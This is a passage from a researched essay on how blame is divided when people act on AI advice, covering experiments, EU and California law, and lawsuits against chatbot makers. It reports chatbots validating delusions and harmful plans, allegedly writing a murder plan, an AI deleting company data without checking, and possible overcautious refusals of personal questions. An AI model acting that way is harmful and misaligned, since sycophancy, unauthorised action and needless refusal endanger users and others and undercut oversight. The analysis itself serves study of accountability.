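AI advice worked as well as human advice as an excuse, although the researchers had expected it to work less well because people see AI as having less intent of its own. When observers divided responsibility between the adviser and a selfish person who had followed the advice, they assigned slightly less to an AI adviser (35.74 out of 100) than to a human one (37.79).

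Leib and colleagues suggest several reasons why this difference did not affect punishment, including that observers may not have wanted to pay for it. But the difference may also have been too small to matter. With human advisers, the adviser's share was about 22 points higher when a selfish person had followed the advice than when they had ignored it, and punishment was 1.86 points lower. If punishment changes in proportion to responsibility, a difference of about 2 points in responsibility would change it by only:

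1.86 × 2.05 / 21.85 ≈ 0.17 points

The results are compatible with an effect of that size, and the researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of one full point.

The responsibility ratings also call for some caution. Observers gave human advisers about 16 points even when a selfish person had ignored their advice to be prosocial. Such advisers don't seem responsible for anything, so the scale may have encouraged observers to give each side some points.

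Keeping £4 is also less serious than letting a colleague take the blame, and angrier observers may care less about advice. Leib and colleagues mention judges who fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI, so the excuse has limits.

### Tools that share the blame

The MIT study *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) tested the same excuse in more serious cases. Participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed. The reduction was about as large as for a human adviser, even though participants expected the algorithm to be less accurate.

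People can assign responsibility to an AI without thinking of it as a person. In the driving experiment by Longin and colleagues, participants gave an active AI assistant part of the responsibility but still described it as a tool. It didn't matter whether the assistant spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. The researchers then showed the crash story without the AI label to 194 other people, who did not hold the device more responsible when it was active.

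It is less clear that the AI label helped the driver. An active AI lowered the driver's rating by 28 points, but an active device that wasn't AI also lowered it by 17. Longin and colleagues treat the 17-point drop as no effect because their main statistical test was not significant, although the margin of error they report for it excludes zero. Perhaps any working safety device makes a driver look somewhat less responsible, but people blame the device itself only when it is AI.

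The AI also received more credit than blame. Participants rated an active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the car crashed. After a crash, they rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI, but when the driver avoided one, they rated the two about equally responsible. People who rely on AI at work could likewise share the credit for successes but receive most of the blame for failures.

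In some stories, people blame the AI more than its user. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people rated an AI system's blame at 78.4 on average and its user's at 45. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome, and a fifth of their explanations mentioned its autonomy. The experiment used a single story, so the balance may differ in other cases.

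### Blaming a robot for its advice

An adviser can deserve blame for bad advice whatever the other person does with it. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, asked 555 people about a repairman in a coal mine. A runaway train will kill four miners unless he switches it to another track, where it will kill one. He asks his assistant, who is either a human or a robot, what to do. Participants rated the assistant's blame for its suggestion from 0 to 10:

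| Suggestion | Robot assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the train | 4.16 | 3.30 |
| Do not switch it | 5.26 | 3.39 |

Many people think a robot can't deserve blame, but the rest seem to blame it more than they would blame a person, especially when it recommends doing nothing. Of the 370 participants who read about a robot, 38.9% said that it was not a proper target of blame, and the researchers excluded them from the averages. If each had counted as a zero, the average for robots would be roughly 2.9, below the human average of about 3.3.

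If Owen belongs to the first group, he might think someone who says "the chatbot told me to" hasn't identified anyone who could be at fault. He could still be lenient if he thinks the advice misled Ruth. The experiment can't show whether blaming the robot helps the repairman, because participants judged the advice before he made his choice.

### When the AI gave better advice

AI advice can also count against people who ignore it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases. In one case a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. Some jurors learned that an AI had also examined the scan. The table shows how many sided with the patient's side against the radiologist:

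| The AI's result | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Most of these figures appear in a summary by 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site. The 78.7% comes from AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. An AI that also missed the problem did not significantly help the radiologist, while one that found it left the radiologist clearly worse off.

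Jurors had to decide whether a careful radiologist would have noticed the bleed. The AI's result was evidence about that, because if software could find the bleed, it was possible to see. The jurors were probably not dividing blame between the radiologist and the AI.

The effect of telling jurors about error rates fits this explanation. When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who sided with the patient after the AI had found the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, according to AZmed, since an alarm that is often wrong is easier to ignore. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling other jurors that only 1% of the scans it cleared contained a problem reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

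According to Brown University, lead researcher Michael Bernstein suggested that jurors become more sympathetic when they realise that AI makes mistakes. This explanation fits the false alarms, but it fits the 1% figure less well because that figure makes the AI sound very reliable. Jurors given that figure may instead have concluded that the bleed was hard to see, or that the radiologist had good reason to trust a clear result.

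Evidence of independent work can also make a radiologist's mistake look less careless. Penn State describes a follow-up, published in March 2026, in which the AI correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives the results for 282 jurors. When the radiologist had examined the scan only once, after the AI's alarm, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist made the same mistake but had examined the scan both before and after the alarm, 52.9% did, which is close to the 56.3% for a case without AI.

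### Judging the same treatment with different advice

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues had 2,808 people judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors might have made the same decision.

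The researchers focus on whether the doctor accepted the advice. Doctors who accepted a recommendation for standard care seemed more reasonable than those who rejected it, while accepting or rejecting a recommendation for unusual care made no meaningful difference. But a doctor who rejects advice also gives a different treatment. To separate the advice from the treatment, it helps to compare only the doctors who gave the unusual dose:

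| Judges | AI recommended the unusual dose | AI recommended the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The US public and the German doctors thought the same treatment more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but the German public saw hardly any difference. The first two groups' judgments resemble those in the punishment experiment, where observers were harsher on a selfish choice when the person had ignored better advice. But every doctor in the story received AI advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the AI's support and how much from its opposition.

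### The moral crumple zone

The experiments on advice and driving suggest that AI often reduces blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that people blame a human for the failure of an automated system that the person had little control over. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnographic research, explains the term by comparing it to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

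Suppose Ruth's company buys software that places hundreds of orders an hour, and her only job is to approve them. She can't check them all, but when one is badly wrong, she is on record as having approved it. Her manager can discipline her and leave the software as it is.

Elish analysed several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. Case studies can show how a crumple zone forms, but not how common it is.

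In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to each read two stories about harm involving generative AI and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted a company's data, because it had acted "without checking with anyone first".

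The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript dealt with this differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's new answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| Second juror's new answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
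| Third juror's new answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

The first juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company. The second kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions. The third reduced the company's share and gave more fault to the user and the victim.

In 73% of the 97 answers in which jurors had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share of fault then rose, so the company did not absorb all of the AI's fault. In 27%, the victim or the user gained more fault than they would have if the proportions had stayed the same. Some jurors may have simply changed their minds, because no comparison group answered twice without the new rule. More fault for the user also creates a crumple zone only if the user had little control over what happened. Still, a victim who receives part of the AI's fault could lose compensation for something the jurors had first blamed on software.

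In the four experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, 1,801 participants read about a bank team that had made a mistake with loans, with no sign of which member was at fault. In all four, participants gave the human more of the responsibility when the other team member was an AI than when it was a human colleague. In the second experiment, this seemed to be partly because they thought the AI was less free to choose for itself.

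### When to expect leniency

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. In the experiments on punishment and racial bias, they compared someone who had an adviser with someone who acted alone. In the loan experiments, they compared an AI partner with a human one, and nobody worked alone. An AI could therefore reduce the blame a person receives, but by less than a human colleague would.

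People can blame an operator less because an AI was involved and still blame her more than she deserves. In an invented example, observers would rate her responsibility at 90 if she had worked alone, but they lower it to 60 because of the AI. If she had so little control that she deserved only 20, she is still in a moral crumple zone. Experiments that only compare ratings between groups can't detect this, because researchers would also have to establish how much control the person had.

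The AI's recommendation also matters. Observers will probably be most lenient when the AI recommended what the person did, and when they can easily imagine being persuaded themselves. They will probably be harsher when the person ignored good advice. Suppose the chatbot had told Ruth to confess and she had kept quiet. If Owen read the conversation, he would know that she had considered telling him and decided not to, and he might blame her more than if she had never asked the chatbot.

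A crumple zone is more likely when a human and an AI produce a result together and nobody can tell which of them made the mistake. The human is easy to identify, and people may assume she could have stepped in. A crumple zone is also more likely when a rule prevents observers from blaming the AI, since they must then blame someone else or no one.

Affirmation should be a weaker excuse, because Ruth could use it only to explain why she didn't come forward later. The experiments on punishment and blame all involved advice or assistance given before the outcome, so we can only guess how observers would react to this excuse.

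### Do users judge themselves as others do?

Few researchers have asked users and observers the same question. The fourth experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* did so with 601 people. Some imagined that they belonged to the bank team themselves, while others read about an employee called Jo. They divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the employee's):

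| Partner | Responsibility given to Jo | Responsibility taken by participants themselves |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 64.10 | 55.64 |
| Human colleague | 55.08 | 45.30 |

People judged themselves less harshly than they judged Jo, by about 8 points with an AI partner and 10 with a human one. The two gaps did not differ significantly, so people did not seem especially inclined to use AI to excuse themselves. They also took more responsibility with an AI than with a colleague, and observers thought they should.

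In three experiments with 1,259 people, Dong and Bocian (2024) found instead that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's (*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*). If so, people would find "the chatbot told me to" much more convincing as their own excuse than as someone else's.

The loan experiments may have missed this bias because participants had little to excuse. They only imagined belonging to the team, and nothing in the story suggested that they had personally done anything wrong. Someone who has actually deceived a colleague has a stronger reason to blame the AI.

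Ratings from separate experiments show little sign of a large gap between participants and observers. Participants in the die-rolling experiment gave their adviser an average of 27.59 out of 100, and observers in the punishment experiment gave advisers 26.86. But the tasks were different, and both averages combine cases where people followed the advice with cases where they ignored it. In the punishment experiment, ratings differed by about 20 points depending on whether the advice was followed, so the similarity between the two averages may be a coincidence.

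The difference could also go the other way. In the imagined cases about a chief executive's orders, people expected to feel more culpable if they obeyed, but observers blamed them less. Ruth might similarly blame herself for listening to a chatbot even after Owen has forgiven her.

The gap between how much others blame people and how much they blame themselves matters more when they have little control. In the drone task by Faas and colleagues, overseers with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those with several. If outsiders saw only that a human had approved the drone's last action, they might blame an overseer who had one option much more than she blames herself, and her judgment might be better justified. To test this, researchers would need to show observers the same crash with and without the information that she had no alternative.

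Leib and colleagues came close to a direct comparison because they had both real decision-makers and real observers. They could have asked the decision-makers to divide responsibility on the same scale as the observers, but they would have needed many more decision-makers, since 60 people split across five kinds of advice leaves only about 12 per group.

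## What this means for rules on accountability

Legislators and judges can decide who has to answer for harm, regardless of how responsible the people involved feel. Some rules stop people from using AI as an excuse. Others require a competent person to oversee an AI system, or make the company that supplies it liable. Few of these rules would apply to a private wrong like Ruth's silence, but people make the same excuses at work and in court.

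### Rules that refuse the excuse

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined defence lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt for filing a brief in a murder appeal which cited witnesses that ChatGPT had invented. According to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and expected "a bulletproof summary". He said he hadn't understood how far AI could make up facts, and called the error "an honest mistake".

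Aarons was pleading ignorance, which is a different excuse from saying that ChatGPT was responsible for the brief. The justices seem to have thought his ignorance was his own fault. One asked, "Counsel, do you watch the news?", because stories about lawyers misled by AI were common. Aarons was like the man in the treadmill example who ignored a warning sign above the button. The court punished him for failing to check the brief and also criticised his lack of remorse and of concern for his client.

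A strict rule suits this kind of mistake because a lawyer can check a brief against the trial record to see whether a witness exists, whereas Ruth has no record that would show whether her silence was wrong. Judges have disciplined dozens of lawyers over AI-generated filings, and new cases keep appearing. The new cases don't prove that fines fail to deter, because more lawyers may be using AI, and nobody counts the ones who checked their work after reading about a colleague's punishment.

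California has a more general rule, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes this prohibition as "narrow but targeted". The defendant can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault.

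Legislators were mostly guarding against a future problem. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators, found no defendant who had won with this defence. Its main example of an attempt is from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

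The bill's opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about the AI, even when it was relevant to whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear that defendants could still present such evidence.

If Ruth's AI agent lied to Owen that a supplier had raised its prices, he could sue her in California for the resulting harm. She couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent had lied on its own initiative, but she could argue that she had no reason to expect a lie or that the agent's maker was partly to blame. The law that rules out the first defence matters less if a chatbot only advised Ruth to keep quiet, because then she did the harmful thing herself. California already holds people responsible for their wilful acts, and bad advice doesn't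 make an act less wilful.

Assembly Bill 316, which prevents defendants from blaming the AI, also leaves open who should bear the share of fault that people might otherwise give to it. When mock jurors had to reassign that share, some of them gave part of it to the user or the victim, so the law doesn't ensure that the right person pays.

### Rules that require a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires a human overseer for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists education, asylum and criminal proceedings among the high-risk areas, and cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A chatbot that someone asks about a quarrel at work would not normally be classed as high-risk.

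The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the overseer must be able to do. Companies have to supply the system in a form that lets the overseer:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely
- "remain aware" of automation bias

These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in general and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow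 preparation by national authorities. It also relaxes a separate duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that companies will comply by simply telling overseers that automation bias exists. The experiment with warning labels on an affirming chatbot suggested that awareness alone may achieve little.

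The duty may also fall on the wrong company. Article 14 addresses the provider, which builds the system. But automation bias also depends on the overseer's workload, training and tiredness, which are mostly controlled by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should therefore have to address automation bias too, although the Act mentions it only for providers.

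These rules would be difficult to enforce, because an overseer who accepts one bad recommendation may have been careless or may have considered the case and agreed. Investigators would need to review many decisions to tell the difference. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

Sometimes it isn't clear what the overseer should have done. In one example, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's fairness test of at least 80%. An overseer might still decide that the process was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's test.

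### When the overseer only approves

If Ruth has to approve 300 software-generated orders an hour, she has 12 seconds for each. She can override the system by rejecting an order, but she can't find out whether a quantity is wrong before the next order arrives. It is hard to see how she could "effectively" oversee the system, as Article 14 requires.

Her employer could set the software to show her only unusual orders. If there were ten an hour, she would have six minutes for each. But she would then depend on the software to recognise unusual orders, and she would never see a mistake in an order it classified as normal.

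In an interview for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter objected that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Human approval can even make matters worse if everyone else stops checking because of it. The drone study also suggested that an overseer may sincerely accept responsibility without having had any useful control.

European data-protection law offers a better test. It restricts decisions that companies make about people solely by automated means, and a company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on each one. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the automated score had determined the lender's final decision. If it had, the decision could count as automated even though a person at the lender could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude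 that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data-protection law.

This test measures what the human contributes. If Ruth approves every order, including the absurd ones, the software is making the decisions, whatever her job title. But if she approves almost everything because the software is almost always right, her record could look very similar. A company could tell which is happening by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue and checking whether she stops them.

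For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each of them misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The two checkers' mistakes may not be independent, because both see the same suggestion from the system. If the same faces fool both, the pair will miss one in five, as each would alone. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking, much as bystanders did less when they thought somebody else could help.

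Some systems are exempt from these rules because their providers have assessed them and decided that they pose no significant risk. One condition that can justify this decision is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Such a system resembles a chatbot that comments on what Ruth has already done. The law treats this as safer, but an AI that agrees with a finished decision can make people more confident in it.

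### Does accountability make people check?

Oversight should work better if overseers know that they will have to explain themselves, as the flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick suggested. Laux and Ruschemeier also list accountability for outcomes among the factors that researchers think affect automation bias.

The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to justify. An overseer who expects punishment only for bad results might protect herself by agreeing with the AI. Mock jurors were harder on radiologists who missed a problem that an AI had found, so a radiologist who wants to avoid a lawsuit has a reason to defer to the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. If she also has to explain how she reached her decision, she can't just say that the AI flagged a problem, so she has a reason to look at the scan herself.

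The simulator results don't transfer easily to affirmation. A pilot who suspects the automation can look at another instrument. Ruth could look elsewhere too, but the most useful source is Owen, and she is avoiding him. Expecting to explain herself to him might make her imagine his side of the story before she asks the chatbot, or it might equally make her collect reassuring answers to quote to him. The experiments on affirmation by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues didn't test either possibility.

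### Rules that reach the company

A new EU law on defective products lets injured people claim against AI companies without proving that anyone was careless. According to the law firm Covington (2025), EU countries must bring their national laws into line by 9 December 2026. The law applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date (European Parliament summary).

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A warning alone doesn't make a defective product legally safe. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

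Claimants still have to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier in complex cases. If the link is excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that the defect is a likely cause. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

It is less clear how the directive applies to advice and affirmation, because it also states that "information" is not a product. Someone who follows a dangerous recommendation in an e-book can't use these rules against the publisher. An AI company might argue that its chatbot's replies are information too. A claimant could answer that the software produced the reply for one user and that nobody wrote it in advance. The defect would then be the model's tendency to approve of harmful plans, rather than any sentence in its reply. The directive's text supports parts of both arguments, so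 courts will probably have to settle the question.

Owen would gain little either way. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as losing a job. If the stress made Owen ill, he might have a claim, but he would have to show that a defect in the chatbot led to Ruth's silence and that her silence made him ill.

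Under the directive, a court can also reduce what the company owes a user whose own carelessness contributed to her injury. But if the user harms somebody else, as in Ruth and Owen's case, her part in it does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* reports that in February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses fall outside the product rules must rely on other laws, including national rules on fault and contracts.

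### Lawsuits over validation

In the United States, families and users have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the kind of affirmation the experiments studied, but in far more serious cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers predicted in July that about two dozen such suits could grow to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October.

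These are allegations that the plaintiffs have made:

- In a federal wrongful death case, the complaint objects that ChatGPT would "validate a user's paranoid delusions" and so endanger the people around him, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.
- Harrison Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, describes a suit over the suicide of an Alabama woman whose religious delusions ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged.
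- Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit in which ChatGPT allegedly fed a woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him.

In the last of these, the chatbot allegedly confirmed the woman's reasons and then told her what to do. Other suits concern only advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit in which a man claims that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment.

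OpenAI disputes its responsibility in lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The company answers that ChatGPT did not cause his death, that it urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replies that the right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting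 Suit*).

Several judges have let such cases move forward. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped 13 of them, including the Raine case. In the federal wrongful death case, the judge refused to make the plaintiffs wait for a related state case. In an earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, a judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence. Another judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. None of these four rulings found that a chatbot had caused an injury or death.

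Causation will be hard to prove, even if chatbots do cause harm. Imagine 100 people in a similar crisis. Without a chatbot, five of them would have hurt someone. After talking to an affirming one, eight do. If the chatbot stopped nobody who would otherwise have acted, it made the difference in three of the eight cases:

probability that the chatbot made the difference = (8 − 5) / 8 = 37.5%

A US civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. With these invented numbers, all eight claims could fail even though the company would have caused three of the injuries. Chat logs might help to identify those three, but people who seek approval have often already made their plans, and a log can't show what they would have done without the approval.

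### Auditing models before release

Lawsuits begin after someone has been harmed. Another proposal is to audit models for sycophancy before companies release them. An auditor would only have to prove that too many of a model's replies endorse things they shouldn't, not that a particular reply caused a user to act.

The obvious measure is how often a model endorses users' actions, as in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. But a company could pass such an audit by making its model disapprove of nearly everyone. A fairer audit would also include people who had behaved well. Here are two invented models:

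| Model | Approves when the user was wrong | Approves when the user was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| B | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

Model B is much less sycophantic, but it is worse at telling right from wrong. If it always gives a verdict, it condemns 60% of the people who did nothing wrong, and it could lead them to make apologies they don't owe. An audit should report how often a model excuses people who did wrong and how often it condemns people who didn't, and regulators would have to decide which mistake is worse. For people who blame themselves for someone else's violence, Model B could be the more harmful model.

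Auditors would also need to agree on who was in the wrong. Reddit readers are a convenient source of verdicts but not an authority on ethics. Auditors could avoid this problem by presenting the model with the same conflict from each side. If it tells Ruth that she was right to keep quiet and tells Owen that she was wrong, it is siding with whoever is asking, and an auditor can see this without deciding which of them is right. Some inconsistency would be reasonable if the two accounts contained different facts, so the auditor would have to keep the facts the same.

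A short test could still miss what happens over weeks of conversation, when a model has a lot of information about a user but only that user's version of events. Companies also update their models often, so an audit would have to be repeated to stay useful.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, give a short summary. Put in terms of the usual conditions for moral responsibility, the argument runs roughly as follows:

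1. People are fully responsible only for what they can control and foresee.
2. The behaviour of a learning system depends on what it has learned, and neither its designers nor its operators can fully predict or explain it.
3. So the system can do harm for which neither its designers nor its operators are fully responsible.
4. The system isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either.

Radanliev accepts that opaque systems make it harder to assign responsibility, but he thinks the problem lies in how people delegate. He asks what authority they gave the system, how they can interrupt it and where it fails. For example, if a company released a system that nobody could stop, the company would be responsible for that decision. He also argues that people who see a machine as a moral agent examine its designers and owners less closely.

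A defender of the gap could reply that this shows whom we should put in charge, but not that this person deserves blame for something they couldn't foresee. That reply is weaker for chatbots than it seems, because a company can foresee a pattern of harm without foreseeing each case. Suppose tests show that a model approves of a harmful plan in 1% of the conversations where a user proposes one. If users propose a million such plans, the company can expect about 10,000 approvals. It doesn't know which users will receive them, but it knows enough to decide whether to release the model.

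Product liability avoids much of the dispute because a company can owe compensation without deserving blame. This helps injured people, but it doesn't answer Matthias's argument, which is about moral responsibility.

In Ruth's case the gap is smaller still, because she meets the usual conditions for responsibility whatever we decide about the company. The argument is stronger when an AI agent acts without her knowledge, or when a chatbot has reinforced a delusion so severe that the user no longer understands what they are doing.

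Bertina and Shakeri focus more on the relationship between chatbots and their users. They argue that people experience a chatbot as a counsellor who understands them, though nobody in that relationship can be held accountable for the advice. They call this "advisory intimacy without a subject". They cite an experiment in which people read answers to 50 problems from newspaper advice columns and rated ChatGPT's as more balanced, empathetic and helpful than the columnists'. The participants still preferred to take their own problems to a human.

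Part of their case depends on the disputed claim that language models only predict words and have no understanding, but the rest does not. Even a chatbot that reasons well loses nothing by giving bad advice. If Ruth had asked a human counsellor, Owen could at least have been angry with that person.

Friends often give bad advice without legal liability, so a lack of formal accountability is not new. But a friend might hesitate to tell Ruth to keep quiet because they may meet Owen at a party. The company behind the chatbot can compensate people and change the model, but none of its staff considered Ruth's question.

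### Whom does liability warn?

The threat of liability can influence people only if they think it might apply to them. Suppose Ruth suspects that a chatbot's advice is bad but follows it because she hopes to blame the chatbot later. A rule that disallows this excuse removes her reason for following the advice. But if the chatbot has convinced her that she did nothing wrong, she may never think the rule applies to her.

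A simple calculation shows the difference:

expected penalty = chance of discovery × chance that others will blame her × penalty

Say Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that her company will find out, and it would then cost her £1,000 in pay if her manager blamed her. If she thinks blame is 90% likely, her expected penalty is £450. If the chatbot has persuaded her that any reasonable manager would understand, she might put the chance of blame at 20%, and the expected penalty falls to £100. Doubling the penalty would add £450 in the first case but only £100 in the second. (These numbers are invented too.)

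One reason to put more of the pressure on companies is that they can measure how often their models approve of wrongdoing, while each user sees only their own conversation and may think it is objective. Companies can also change the replies for everyone, including users who are too convinced or too ill for the threat of liability to deter them. Holding only the user liable could make them a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a product that its maker designed to please them.

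But user liability could still deter people whom an AI has convinced that they are right. Ruth could believe that she was right and still expect her manager to be furious, in which case the threat of liability would deter her as much as before. The experiments on affirmation measured how right people thought they were, not whether they expected others to agree. Liability can also influence people before they ask an AI for advice. Someone who knows that she will have to answer for her choice may describe the conflict more fairly, or ask a friend as well.

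If a chatbot's approval excused people, anyone could get an excuse by rephrasing the question until the chatbot approved. The people most willing to do this would probably be those who least deserved an excuse. Ruth knew that Owen was taking the blame for her mistake, and no reply from a chatbot changed that.

The stronger position is to hold both Ruth and the company accountable, without treating the fault of one as reducing the blame on the other. Ruth should answer for what she did with the facts she had, and the company should answer for releasing a model that it knew would reassure people in her position.

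Making companies liable has risks of its own. If Ruth hears that courts blame chatbot makers, she may feel more entitled to blame the maker of hers. Companies might also protect themselves by making their models refuse personal questions or criticise everyone, which would be bad for people who blame themselves for things they didn't do. Before giving any verdict, a chatbot could instead ask Ruth what will happen to Owen. She might ignore the question, but she would see it while she could still tell him.
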